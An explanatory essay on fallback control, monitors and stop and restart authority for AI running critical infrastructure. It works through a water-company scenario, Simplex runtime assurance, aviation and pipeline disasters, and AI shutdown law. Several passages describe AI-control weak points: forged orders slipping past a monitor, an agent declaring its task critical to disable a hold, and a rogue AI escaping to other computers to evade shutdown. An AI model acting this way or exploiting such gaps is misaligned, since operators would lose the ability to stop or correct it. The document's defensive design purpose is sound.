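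Under the European rules in EASA's *CS AWO.B.CATIII.121 General* (2022), a fail-passive system may lose automatic control in the last part of the approach no more than once in a thousand approaches. For a fail-operational system, total loss near the ground must be "extremely remote", and after a first failure the system must behave as a fail-passive one. EASA also requires special precautions against redundant parts disengaging at the same moment, which would leave the aircraft without automatic control.

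Fail-operational landings also have an alert height, at most 200 feet above the runway. If a redundant part fails above that height, the crew must abandon the approach. If it fails below that height, the aircraft can safely finish landing with the remaining parts. Infrastructure operators could mark a similar point in any long sequence, such as reconnecting a power line, so that doubt about authority stops the job before that point but not after it.

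The NATS failure showed that extra copies do not help when every copy contains the same mistake. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) describes another problem with using copies, the "upgrade paradox". If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it and the upgrade has no effect. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails. The paper instead proposes pairing components that work differently but meet the same basic requirement, as an oxygen mask and a pressurised cabin both keep airline passengers alive.

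According to *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008), the Boeing 777 pairs a complex, highly optimised normal flight controller with a secondary controller that uses control laws from the older 747, which had been in service for over 25 years. The normal controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the older laws can handle.

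### A fallback controller, step by step

Sha and colleagues called their design the Simplex architecture. They built it so that factories could try new control software without shutting down. Engineers now use it, and the wider family of methods known as runtime assurance, to run AI that they cannot fully verify. At the water company, it would work like this:

1. The untrusted controller, here the AI agent, proposes when to run the pumps.
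2. A monitor checks the reservoir and the agent's command every ten minutes.
3. The monitor calculates whether the next ten minutes could take the reservoir past the point from which the fallback controller can still recover.
4. If so, the monitor disconnects the agent and gives the pumps to the fallback controller.
5. The agent gets the pumps back once the reservoir is well clear of that point.

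The boundary in step 3 has to lie some distance from the danger. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (Mehmood, Stoller and colleagues, 2020) calls a state admissible if it satisfies every safety limit, and recoverable if the fallback controller can keep the system within those limits from then on. A car five metres from a wall and heading for it at 100 kilometres an hour is in an admissible state because it has not hit anything, but the state is not recoverable because no controller can prevent the crash.

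For the reservoir, the limit is the fire reserve of 2,000 cubic metres. Suppose the morning peak lasts three hours at 900 cubic metres an hour, and the pumps can deliver 750 but need 20 minutes to start. If the agent has left them off, the reservoir loses 300 cubic metres before they start and another 400 during the rest of the peak. The recovery boundary V at the start of the peak is therefore 2,700 cubic metres.

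Mehmood and colleagues add a margin for the largest change that can occur between two checks, and a larger one for switching back:

switch below V + d, return above V + m × d

Here d is 150 cubic metres, the most the level can fall in ten minutes, and m is a number greater than 1. With m at 6, the monitor takes the pumps from the agent at 2,850 cubic metres and returns them at 3,600. Even if the agent then makes the worst possible choice, at least 50 minutes pass before the next switch. *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (Nesti, Salamini and colleagues, 2025) gives another reason for this hysteresis, because alternating between controllers can make a system unstable. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) proposes a minimum time under the fallback controller for the same reason.

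As Sha explains, the monitor rejects only commands that might lead to instability, so it does not need to judge whether the agent's schedule is good. This makes the monitor simple enough to verify, but a forged order to rest the pumps would pass until the reservoir fell to 2,850. The company therefore needs two triggers for the same switch: the monitor, which responds to the water level, and the permission gate, which responds to doubtful authority. The agent should get the pumps back only when both allow it.

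### The condition that makes it work

According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), the guarantee holds only if the monitor and the fallback controller execute correctly in every control cycle. Sha divides this requirement into three properties that engineers must verify: faults in the complex software cannot corrupt the simple part, the simple part runs on time, and it works correctly despite every fault the designers have assumed.

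Sensors are a common weak point. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026) points out that a safety filter using the same corrupted camera images as the planner can fail along with it. If the reservoir's only level sensor sticks at 4,500, the agent, the monitor and the fallback controller will all let it run dry. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) adds shared power, processors, memory, communication and timing to the list of things to check, and calls for proof that the monitor detects trouble early enough.

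Monitors are attractive for fast-changing AI because the safety argument rests on the monitor, so engineers can retrain or replace the AI without redoing that argument. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) argues that this is not true under a widely used way of certifying these systems. A company that swaps one language model for another should therefore check whether the monitor's guarantee depended on how the old model behaved.

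### Tests with learned controllers and AI agents

Nesti and colleagues tested the design on hardware. They ran a neural-network controller on one half of a computer and the sensors, monitor and fallback controller on the other, and used software to isolate the two halves. One experiment balanced a pole on a rotating arm, and the other steered a small rover with a camera and a laser scanner. In both experiments, the fallback prevented faults in the learned controller from causing failures.

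*Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction* (Jäger, Friedrich and Seyffer, 2026) describes tests of a mobile robot that could choose among several fallback controllers as conditions changed. The robot stayed safe under injected faults, and the fallbacks also protected it from a controller trained by imitation. Having several fallbacks lets the robot recover from more situations, so the monitor interrupts the better-performing controller less often.

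*Risk and Anomaly Identification for Distribution Network Optimal Operation* (2026) describes a learned controller for a local power network that measures its own uncertainty and hands control to a conventional optimiser when that uncertainty passes a threshold. Engineers set the threshold using past critical cases, so that the optimiser takes over in a chosen share of them. This would not help when the controller is wrong but its measured uncertainty is low.

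The test closest to the water company's problem used a language model to supervise a distillation column, which separates a liquid mixture by boiling it. Rosenthal (2026), in *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, let the model set purity targets every five minutes in a simulation, while ordinary control loops operated the valves. Before accepting a target, a gate copied the simulated column, ran the copy 30 minutes ahead and checked the forecast against nine limits. If the forecast broke any limit, the gate kept the last accepted target.

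Without the gate, the model moved the column to a new operating point with about a third of the error of a standard industrial controller, but it had about ten times the controller's error when keeping the column steady as the feed changed. In six of ten runs at one operating point, the model began using the column's drifting state as its new target. The gate cut the near-worst error at that operating point from 11.5 to 0.77, in Rosenthal's units.

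The gate accepted the early drift because each forecast looked safe for 30 minutes. By the time it blocked a target, the last accepted one had also drifted, and the gate then rejected the model's attempt to return to the correct target. Rosenthal writes that the gate contains drift but does not recover from it. A one-line change to the model's instructions stopped the drift in all ten runs.

The gate blocked 590 of 1,839 proposals, 534 of them because the required purity was exactly equal to a safety limit, so tiny fluctuations crossed it. At one operating point, all 50 runs ended at the first step because the gate had no earlier target to fall back on. Engineers who add a gate to an existing plant should therefore leave room between the normal target and the limit, and give the gate an approved target before it starts.

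### Limits approved in advance

A fallback controller needs authority too, so the company has to decide beforehand what it may do, between which limits and for how long.

Sharma and Pursiainen note that the EU's AI Act calls for built-in constraints that a high-risk system cannot override itself, where relevant. *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (2025) gives examples of measures cities could approve and rehearse. A power company would rotate any cuts among districts, limit how unequal they become, and exempt clinics and lifts. Traffic signals would switch to fixed timings that give pedestrians a turn in every cycle. Such arrangements are still uncommon even where the stakes are lower. *From PID to Reinforcement Learning in Building HVAC Control* (2026), a review of heating and ventilation control, lists authority limits, fallback rules and hand-over conditions as the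 most immediate item on its research agenda.

The simplest limit is to keep the last setting. This needs no model or second controller, but the equipment, like any fail-last device, won't adjust when demand changes. Keeping the last approved schedule is often better because it already includes routine changes, such as slowing the pumps after midnight.

Drone operators have to plan for a lost radio link before every flight. Typically the drone waits briefly for the link to return, then flies a programmed route to a holding point and lands at a chosen site. In the United States, a larger drone also changes its transponder code to 7400, which signals to air traffic controllers that nobody is flying it remotely. They know the route in advance, so they can move other aircraft out of the way.

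A lost-link procedure only helps if it starts. In August 2010, a US Navy Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, lost its control link during a test flight in Maryland. It flew about 23 miles and entered restricted airspace near Washington before operators regained control. The Navy blamed a software problem that had kept the aircraft from returning to base.

Fixed sites can do the same by keeping control local. *IOGRUCloud* (2026) reports on climate control at more than 30 indoor farms and similar facilities over seven years. Some sites lost their internet connection for hours or days and kept operating normally, because the control logic ran on site and the remote service only optimised it.

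### When a spacecraft may not retreat

Spacecraft usually respond to a serious fault by entering safe mode. They stop their observations, point their solar panels at the Sun or their antenna at Earth, and wait for instructions. This is a nearly ideal hold in deep space, where the craft can coast for weeks.

NASA's New Horizons probe entered safe mode on 4 July 2015, ten days before its only pass by Pluto, after its main computer became overloaded. Sending a command and receiving a reply took about nine hours, but the team restored the probe in time to start the flyby sequence on 7 July. Engineers had disabled the usual switch to safe mode for that sequence. If a fault occurred, the probe would try to fix it and rejoin the timeline, because it would have missed Pluto while waiting for help from Earth.

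Disabling a hold is justified when the opportunity cannot return and the designers have rehearsed the sequence. Letting an AI agent declare its own task critical is dangerous because the agent could then switch off the hold. Engineers should name the exempt sequences in advance, and each exemption should expire when its sequence ends.

### The reservoir under a level controller

At the water company, the hold therefore applies to only one layer. The gate suspends the agent's schedule changes and its login to the pump controllers, but the agent can still read the sensors and recommend actions. A simple level controller takes over the pumps. Separate float switches still stop the pumps if the reservoir is about to overflow, and a pump still trips if it overheats.

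Suppose the company has authorized the level controller to start the pumps when the reservoir holds 3,500 cubic metres and stop them at 5,500. When the doubtful order to stop pumping arrives, the reservoir holds 4,500, so the controller could leave the pumps running or turn them off. The company can decide in advance that the controller will respond to a doubtful stop order by turning the pumps off until the reservoir falls to 3,500.

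That gives the supervisor or the laboratory two hours to answer at average demand, and about five in the quietest part of the night. If the intake is contaminated, no more bad water enters the reservoir during that time. If the order is forged, the attacker can only lower the reservoir, which stays well above the fire reserve. If nobody answers, the pumps restart at 3,500 and the risk of contamination returns.

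The lower limit also has to allow for pumps that fail to start. *Risk-Aware Pump Control in Water Supply Systems* (Kley-Holsteg, 2026) sets such limits for a simplified waterworks, using a German supplier's data. The reservoir must hold enough to meet the next hour's demand with no inflow, taking demand as the average of the highest 5 percent of forecasts. At the water company, a reservoir at 3,500 would reach its fire reserve in 1 hour 40 minutes during the morning peak. If a crew needs longer than that to arrive and start the pumps by hand, the limit is too low.

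The town would hardly notice the change of controller. Kley-Holsteg's best schedule cost up to 9 percent less than one that ignored electricity prices, so one night of simple level control would add at most a modest amount to the company's electricity bill. The company could allow level control for 12 hours, then require staff to take over or approve an extension.

### The minimal risk condition

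SAE J3016, the standard that defines levels of driving automation, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for the state in which a vehicle's fallback should end. This is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. The car might stop in its lane, pull over or drive back to a depot, and the standard does not specify which of these is good enough.

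In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith argues for limits on what counts as a minimal risk condition. Smith wrote after the San Francisco blackout, when some Waymo cars waited in intersections for remote staff. Under J3016, a level 4 system must reach a minimal risk condition without human help, while a level 3 system may rely on a person to take over. Smith writes that a car is arguably only level 3 if it simply pauses in an active lane where a human driver would not. Under that reading, companies could no longer count every stop as a successful fallback.

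Smith also wants emergency plans that cover lost communications, overwhelmed remote staff and cars that block each other. A robotaxi that is ready to move can be stuck behind another one, so staff may have to free the cars in a particular order.

A minimum requirement that cars simply leave the lane would be a mistake, as a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023 shows. A human-driven car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car run by Cruise. The Cruise car braked but ran over her, then stopped. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact and did not detect that she was underneath. The car then started to pull over, as its designers intended after a minor collision, and dragged her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles an hour. She survived with serious injuries.

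When the car stopped, it was in the safest state available, but its fallback then moved it out of that state. An engineering review Cruise commissioned from Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known some kind of impact had occurred and would not have driven on without investigating. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits later that month. In November, Cruise recalled 950 vehicles to change the software so they would remain stopped after certain crashes.

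The Waymo cars in the blackout should have moved, and the Cruise car should have stayed still. Asking what a careful human driver would do gives the right answer in both cases, while a fixed rule about lanes would not. But a car can apply the careful-driver standard only if it knows enough about its situation, and the Cruise car did not. After any collision, the software should therefore treat pulling over as a high-consequence action and keep the car still until it has good evidence that nobody is under or beside it.

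### Cost, practice and compromised systems

Keeping a service running can be expensive. A fail-operational aircraft carries extra autopilots, and a power network with two controllers needs two sets of software that match the real network. Nesti and colleagues put both controllers on one computer to save space and power, but a fault in that computer could disable both. For a reservoir, a level controller and a float switch cost little compared with a town running out of water. The extra equipment may not be worth buying for a process that can safely stop for a day, such as an ordinary packaging line.

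Backups can also develop hidden faults while idle, as safety sensors do. If a fallback controller develops one such fault every ten years on average, it will be out of order about 5 percent of the time with yearly tests and about 0.4 percent with monthly tests. A test should use the real pumps, because a controller that starts correctly in simulation may still have a disconnected cable. The water company could run on the level controller for one ordinary night each month, with staff watching.

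Those nights would also give staff practice. Handing control to people is a safe fallback only if they have practised for the situation they take over. On 1 June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed probes of Air France flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft was flying level and was still controllable, as a fail-passive system should leave it. The crew's inputs then stalled it, and it hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board. French investigators recommended more training in flying by hand at high altitude.

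The hardest objection to keeping the service running during a hold is that doing so can let an intruder keep affecting it. Suppose an attacker lowers a chlorine setting slightly, then sends an obviously false order to trigger a hold. A controller that keeps its last setting will keep the attacker's. Rosenthal's gate did something similar by accident when it held a target that had already drifted. The fallback should therefore use settings that engineers have approved and stored where the agent cannot change them.

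An intruder who controls the AI agent may try to keep it connected by arguing that the town depends on it. If the level controller is working, the company can disconnect the agent completely and still supply water. If the intruder may have reached the level controller too, staff should isolate it and work the pumps by hand. Manual operation may deliver less water, but it is then the safest option because the intruder cannot reach it.

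The time limit for each kind of hold depends on what the continuing layer uses up, such as stored water, fuel or staff endurance.

| Suspended layer | Continuing layer | Time limit | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agent's pump schedule | Level controller within approved limits, with separate trips | 12 hours, or less if a crew could no longer arrive in time | Someone confirms or rejects the order, or staff take over |
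| AI agent's targets for a distillation column | Ordinary control loops at an approved target | Until conditions leave the range that engineers approved | An operator sets a target, or the gate accepts a new proposal |
| Learned controller of a power network | Conventional optimiser | While its model still matches the network | Uncertainty stays low for a set period |
| Automatic landing, after a failure above the alert height | Climb away under the pilots or the remaining autopilot | Fuel | A new approach or another airport |
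| Drone's mission, after a lost link | Autopilot on a programmed route | Fuel or battery | The link returns, or the drone lands at its chosen site |
| Spacecraft's observations | Power, pointing and radio | The next event that cannot be repeated | The team on Earth sends new commands |
| Driverless car's trip | Brakes, and steering to the roadside if nobody is in the way | Before the car blocks an emergency route | Evidence that the way is clear, or staff retrieve the car |
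| Every controller an intruder may have reached | Manual operation and hard-wired trips | Endurance of the staff | Engineers restore software they have verified |

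## Who may stop a system, and who may restart it

Every hold ends when someone confirms the order, takes over the pumps or reconnects the agent. An operator should decide who that will be before an emergency begins. Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, divides the problem into four questions: what people can stop and at which point in the system, who may stop it, what evidence is enough, and whose knowledge counts in making or contesting the decision to stop it.

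In each of the three emergencies below, someone had the technical means to act in time to reduce the harm. The outcome depended heavily on whether everyone already knew who had the authority to decide.

### Piper Alpha: waiting for approval

On the evening of 6 July 1988, an explosion started a fire on Piper Alpha, an Occidental oil and gas platform in the North Sea. Pipelines connected it to other platforms, including Occidental's Claymore and Texaco's Tartan. Oil from Tartan and Claymore joined Piper's oil at a junction on the way to shore. While those platforms kept pumping, they maintained the pressure in the shared line, so oil could flow back towards the fire.

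BTW Media points out that the managers of the neighbouring platforms controlled their own production, and that Piper's manager could not shut it down. But the companies had not rehearsed a response to a fire on a connected platform, and the explosion had cut communications. Claymore's manager kept the oil flowing while trying to consult the company's office onshore.

The fire reached the gas lines. IChemE's *Loss Prevention Bulletin 261* says the line from Tartan ruptured at about 22:20, twenty minutes after the first explosions, and released gas at about 3 tonnes a second. Two more lines ruptured at about 22:50 and 23:20. The disaster killed 167 people. Of the 226 people on the platform, 61 survived, according to The Chemical Engineer's *Piper Alpha*.

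According to an engineering account posted by moonmetrix, shutting down the gas lines faster would almost certainly not have prevented the disaster, because the other platforms could not have released the pressure in time. Stopping the oil would probably have made a difference. The first gas line failed after twenty minutes, so the managers had only a few minutes to decide. The delay preserved some oil production, but the companies could have resumed it later if the stop had proved unnecessary.

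Commercial pressure may have contributed to the hesitation. Steve Rae, who survived the fire, told a National Academies workshop that Piper Alpha would normally have shut down for three to six weeks in summer while workers recertified its safety valves. In 1988, he said, Occidental went ahead with the work during production because it considered the oil income too high to give up. A manager in such a company may reasonably expect criticism for an unnecessary stop.

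### Überlingen: two orders and no rule

Airliners carry a collision-warning system called TCAS. When two aircraft are on course to collide, their systems coordinate instructions for one crew to climb and the other to descend. On 1 July 2002, a Tupolev Tu-154 and a DHL Boeing 757 approached each other at the same height near Überlingen in southern Germany. TCAS ordered the Tupolev's crew to climb and the air traffic controller ordered them to descend, within seconds of each other.

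The crew did not answer the controller's first instruction. When the controller repeated it 14 seconds later, they acknowledged it and descended, according to AIN's *German collision was the first of the TCAS era* (2008). One crew member had pointed out that the system "says 'climb'", while another said of the controller, "He is guiding us down". The 757 was also descending because its crew was following an instruction from its own TCAS. The aircraft collided 50 seconds after the first traffic warning, killing all 71 people on board, according to BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

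The German accident investigator, BFU, found that international rules on responding to warnings from TCAS, the onboard collision-avoidance system, were ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers interpreted them differently, according to FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism*. MiGFlug's *Überlingen* reports that the TCAS pilot's guide called the system a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could take to mean that the controller's instructions took priority.

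The BFU concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed TCAS. They would probably also have missed each other if both crews had followed only the controller, who had not told the 757 to change altitude. They collided because one crew followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. Requiring all crews to follow TCAS, or all crews to follow the controller, would have been safer than leaving the choice to each crew.

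In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization gave TCAS instructions precedence over conflicting instructions from air traffic controllers. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided in 2001 after a similar conflict, and Japan's investigators had asked for the same rule eleven days after the Überlingen collision.

Giving TCAS precedence makes sense because it coordinates both aircraft and keeps updating its calculation, while the controller could not see what TCAS had told either crew. But a machine should not always overrule a person. In the earlier example of conflicting orders at a battery site, the fire crew at the gate may know about a danger that no sensor can detect. The operator should give precedence to the person or system with the best information about the immediate danger, and make sure everyone involved knows the rule.

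### Colonial Pipeline: a fast stop and a slow restart

Shortly before 5 a.m. on 7 May 2021, a control-room employee at Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a computer in the company's business network. Colonial's pipelines carry about 45 percent of the fuel used on the US East Coast. The employee told a supervisor, who ordered a shutdown. Joseph Blount, the chief executive, told a Senate committee in June that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had halted all 5,500 miles of pipeline 15 minutes later. Colonial's staff already had authority to stop work when they saw a danger.

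The stop was meant to keep the malware from spreading to the computers that run the pipeline. Investigators later found no evidence that the attackers had reached them, so the stop may have prevented nothing. But nobody could have known that at six in the morning, and people can usually take much longer to decide what to do about a stopped fuel pipeline than about a burning platform.

Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of 12 May, about five and a half days after the stop, and returned to normal operation on 15 May. Drivers rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. The company also paid a ransom of about $4.4 million, and the US government recovered roughly half of it. In 2022, the federal pipeline regulator proposed penalties of nearly $1 million. It alleged that Colonial had not adequately prepared for manual shutdown and restart, and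 that this had contributed to the national disruption.

Colonial had made it easy for staff to stop the pipeline but was less prepared to run it by hand or restart it. A company that lets any employee order a stop will have more stops, so it has more reason to plan for restarts.

### Who has authority under present rules

Existing rules answer only some of Perez's questions.

| Rule | Who may stop | Grounds | Status |
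|---|---|---|---|
| California's refinery standard | Any employee may recommend a shutdown; the qualified operator in charge may order one | A process safety hazard | In force since October 2017, for refineries only |
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The person overseeing a high-risk system | Not specified | Applies from December 2027 or August 2028 |
| EU AI Act, Article 26 | The organisation using the system, which must suspend its use | Reason to think that the system presents a risk | Same dates |
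| Joint government guidance on AI in operational technology | People the operator chooses | Thresholds the operator sets | Voluntary |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | Nobody named | None | In force since 2025 |

Federal rules assign emergency shutdown to qualified operators, while the worker who notices the danger may have only the right to refuse work that could cause death or serious injury. California's refinery rule, written after a 2012 fire at Chevron's Richmond refinery, requires employers to let that worker recommend a partial or complete shutdown. This lets people near the hazard raise the alarm without letting them shut down a unit themselves, which could be dangerous if they did not know the correct sequence.

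Public authorities' powers vary too. A US workplace safety inspector who finds an imminent danger cannot close the plant; the Secretary of Labor has to ask a court for an order. The US environmental regulator can issue its own order, lasting up to 60 days, when going to court first is impracticable. European law requires governments to prohibit a major-hazard site from operating when its safety measures are seriously deficient.

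Formal authority to stop a system does not guarantee that anyone will use it in time. Airline pilots must abandon a landing if the approach is unstable, but they do so in only about 3 percent of unstable approaches, according to research that Perez cites. Operators therefore need to practise ordering a stop and to check afterwards whether people used their authority when they should have.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to build in a stop button or a similar procedure that halts the system in a safe state. The Act does not define a safe state. Article 26 requires the deployer, the organisation using the system, to monitor it, suspend its use if it may present a risk, and inform the provider and the authorities. No public authority may order anyone to press the Article 14 button, although authorities can restrict or recall a system by other means.

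These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed them to 2 December 2027 for most high-risk uses, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products, as The National Law Review reported that month. High-risk uses include safety components in the supply of water, gas and electricity. The water company's agent might not count as high-risk if it only schedules pumps and separate equipment provides the protection, even though its schedule could empty the reservoir.

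In their more practical joint guidance, CISA and ASD's ACSC write that humans are ultimately responsible for functional safety, and ask operators to define each person's role so that responsibility is clear after an incident. They recommend ways to return from AI to conventional automation or manual control, and limits on AI that controls equipment without a person involved. They also advise operators to secure a contractual right to turn off AI features in equipment they buy. That right may matter more to a water company than the supplier's stop button, because the company can use it without waiting for the supplier.

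### The shutdown duty Montana removed

Montana nearly adopted a stronger law. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom*, the bill as introduced would have required anyone using AI to control critical infrastructure to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control within a reasonable time. Deployers would also have had to consider how a shutdown might disrupt infrastructure and, every year, test a plan for running the facility without the AI (Montana Legislature, 2025).

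Legislators removed those duties, and the Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) requires only a reasonable risk management policy. The deployer must develop it "after deploying the system", and a plan prepared under federal requirements is enough. The duty covers AI that makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the Act does not define. It excludes AI intended for narrow procedural tasks, so a company might argue that routine pump scheduling is exempt.

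The Act also requires state restrictions on the private use of computing to be demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. A company could try to use this provision to challenge a state agency's broad rule on stopping AI. The original bill came much closer to what a utility needs because it covered both stopping the system and the service that must continue afterwards.

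California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, require large AI developers to report critical safety incidents. Perez notes that neither law gives the agency that receives these reports the power to stop a model.

### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported harms and near harms, to find out what happens in practice. Two language models from different companies, Claude and Codex, independently coded 1,400 incidents. Perez excluded 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm and analysed the remaining 1,213.

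No person or mechanism stopped the system in 972 of the 1,213 cases, or about 80 percent. In the other 241, companies withdrew their own systems in 76 cases, government agencies ordered 58 stops, and courts ordered 41. Platforms or other infrastructure providers accounted for 34 stops, and built-in technical stops for 32.

Perez also asked what was missing when a stop was possible in principle but unavailable at the time.

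| Incidents | Authority missing | Technical means missing |
|---|---|---|
| All 632 | 506 | 126 |
| 64 involving physical harm | 13 | 51 |
| 35 involving highly autonomous systems | 5 | 30 |

In another 340 incidents, a stop was available but nobody used it.

Missing authority is the more common problem overall, but missing technical means are more common in cases involving physical harm or autonomous systems, which are closer to infrastructure. This suggests that naming a person with authority to stop a system would often be useless without a working valve, switch or permission gate. The evidence is thin, though. Of the 51 physical-harm cases with missing technical means, 18 involved chatbots and similar systems, 15 involved vehicles, 9 involved robots, and the rest were a mixture that included navigation apps.

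The database collects things that went wrong and may omit stops that prevented harm, so the 80 percent figure does not measure how often AI stops fail in general. Perez also did not count a withdrawal after the harm was complete as a stop. The two models' answers matched in 80 percent of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only 60 percent on whether a stop had been feasible. Perez rechecked 24 of the harder cases where the answers matched and changed five.

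Another reason for the large share of missing legal authority is that Perez counted deepfakes and other AI-generated content spread through platforms as legal gaps, although reliable technical screening was not feasible either.

Perez then examined 40 laws, standards and company policies on AI. Seven contain binding requirements to stop something or make stopping possible, and only three of those apply to AI systems in operation: the EU AI Act, one of two Korean acts, and Vietnam's AI law. None fully specifies how to coordinate a stop, what to preserve or when to resume.

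The survey's figure of "seven out of 40" understates the stopping powers that cover infrastructure. Thirteen of the 40 are state laws on companion chatbots, and the survey leaves out laws that govern existing activities in which people now use AI, such as vehicle codes. A refinery regulator, for example, can close a dangerous plant whether a person or an AI runs it. These older powers cover the physical plant better than they cover a remote model on which many plants depend.

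### When someone stops the supplier

An infrastructure company can lose access to its AI because of a dispute it has no part in. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public. It also gave a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted. Three days later, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to both models for all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic could not separate users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

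The government cited a way to bypass the models' safeguards. Anthropic replied that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Access returned in stages after Anthropic trained a classifier (software that detects a particular kind of request) to block the bypass, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July.

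Perez cites an Axios report that Anthropic had 90 minutes to take down Fable. If the water company's agent had relied on Fable, the company would have lost the agent for 19 days with at most 90 minutes' notice, and probably none. That outage would have lasted nearly forty times the 12-hour limit the company set for its level controller, so it needs either a second supplier or enough trained people to run the pumps without AI for weeks.

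The withdrawal also reached far more users than the order required, because Anthropic had no way to stop service more narrowly. A supplier to infrastructure should be able to suspend one customer, region or function while the others keep running. Regulators could require this ability and, when a delay is safe, give essential services time to switch to an alternative. A delay would be unwise if the model itself were attacking those services.

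Proposed US legislation has begun to address the problem. California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have required developers to consider whether shutting down a model might disrupt critical infrastructure. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in Congress in July 2026, would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order a shutdown after a defined incident. The bill mentions backup systems among the measures to consider, but sets no time limit on the order and no conditions for resuming service.

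Cutting the electricity supply is an even cruder stop. Colgan, Bradley and colleagues (2026), in *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI*, a study from Brown University, consider a moderately dangerous AI system that has escaped its operator's control but still runs on identifiable equipment. They arrange the possible responses from least to most drastic:

1. Detect and monitor the system's activity.
2. Disconnect it from networks or cancel its credentials.
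3. Shut down the model.
4. Shut down the data centre.
5. Force other companies to cut the data centre's network connections.
6. Disconnect the data centre from the electricity grid.

Colgan and colleagues conclude that neither federal nor state officials could lawfully cut power to a data centre quickly. If the companies involved refused to act, officials would realistically have to go to court. They might also have trouble finding the right building, because running a model takes much less computing power than training one and can be done at smaller, more numerous sites. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection. Disconnection would also fail if the system could move to other computers first. The study covers only US authority and does not propose a new procedure.

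When an AI agent attacks a utility such as a water company, the most useful step is usually to cancel the agent's login at the company's own permission gate. This takes seconds and doesn't require knowing where the model is running or getting a court order. Staff also need to check the equipment, because commands already sent to the pumps may still execute. The company should require authentication for any stop order sent over a network, because someone could forge one and halt many sites at once. A stop button at a pump station can have looser controls, because misusing it requires being there and affects only that site.

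### Restart as a separate decision

Ordering a stop requires evidence that continuing may be dangerous, while ordering a restart requires evidence that the danger has gone or is under control and that the equipment is fit to run after standing idle. A false alarm may justify resuming immediately once someone has confirmed that it was false.

The Piper Alpha fire probably began with the restart of a pump. Workers had removed a safety valve from the pump while it was out of service for maintenance. When the other pump failed that evening, the night crew knew about the maintenance but not the missing valve. They started the first pump, and gas escaped.

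At many industrial sites, each worker who needs a machine to stay off puts a personal lock on its switch, and normally only that worker may remove it. The same principle suits holds. If the permission gate suspended a pump over a doubtful signature and an engineer suspended it over a leaking seal, verifying the signature should release only the gate's hold.

### How the Boeing 737 MAX returned to service

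Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, one in Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight-control software called MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down because a faulty sensor indicated it was too high. China grounded the MAX on 11 March 2019, Europe's regulator on 12 March, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order let aircraft already in the air continue to their next planned landing.

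The FAA had an earlier chance to ground the fleet. After the first crash, it estimated that there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's lifetime if nobody fixed the software. It warned pilots and allowed flights to continue while Boeing worked on a fix. The second crash killed 157 people before the new software was ready.

The FAA lifted the grounding on 18 November 2020, after 20 months, having set no return date. It required evidence that the fix removed the known danger but, as Perez points out, not a finished accident investigation. The new software compared two sensors, acted only once each time it detected a high angle of attack, and left the pilots enough control to counter it. Regulators reviewed the design and flight-tested it.

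Airlines then had to install the new software, reroute some wiring, test the sensors and fly each aircraft without passengers before returning it to service. Pilots also needed new training, including time in a simulator, because repairing the software alone would have left them unprepared for another failure.

Several parties had to approve the 737 MAX's return to service. Boeing proposed the fix, the FAA approved the design and the airlines completed the work on each aircraft. The FAA also took back from Boeing the job of certifying each newly built MAX. Europe's regulator made its own decision in January 2021 and added conditions. This division of authority reduced the influence of Boeing, which stood to gain most from an early restart.

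The grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, and airlines lost revenue as well, but passengers could usually travel on other aircraft. A town cannot wait 20 months for water. An infrastructure operator should therefore decide on the service and the AI separately. At the water company, the order of return might be:

1. Staff or the level controller resume pumping as soon as someone confirms that the water is safe, with the agent still disconnected.
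2. Security staff replace any stolen credentials and compare the agent's software and settings with a verified copy.
3. The agent recommends schedules for a trial period while operators run the pumps.
4. The operations manager and a security engineer both sign before the agent controls any pumps.
5. The agent controls one station before it returns to the others, and loses permission again if the original problem recurs.

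The second signature should come from someone whose bonus or performance review does not depend on a quick restart. If the doubtful order came through a compromised manager, that manager should not sign. The company also needs substitutes for both signers, or an absence could prolong the outage.

### Liability for stopping and for continuing

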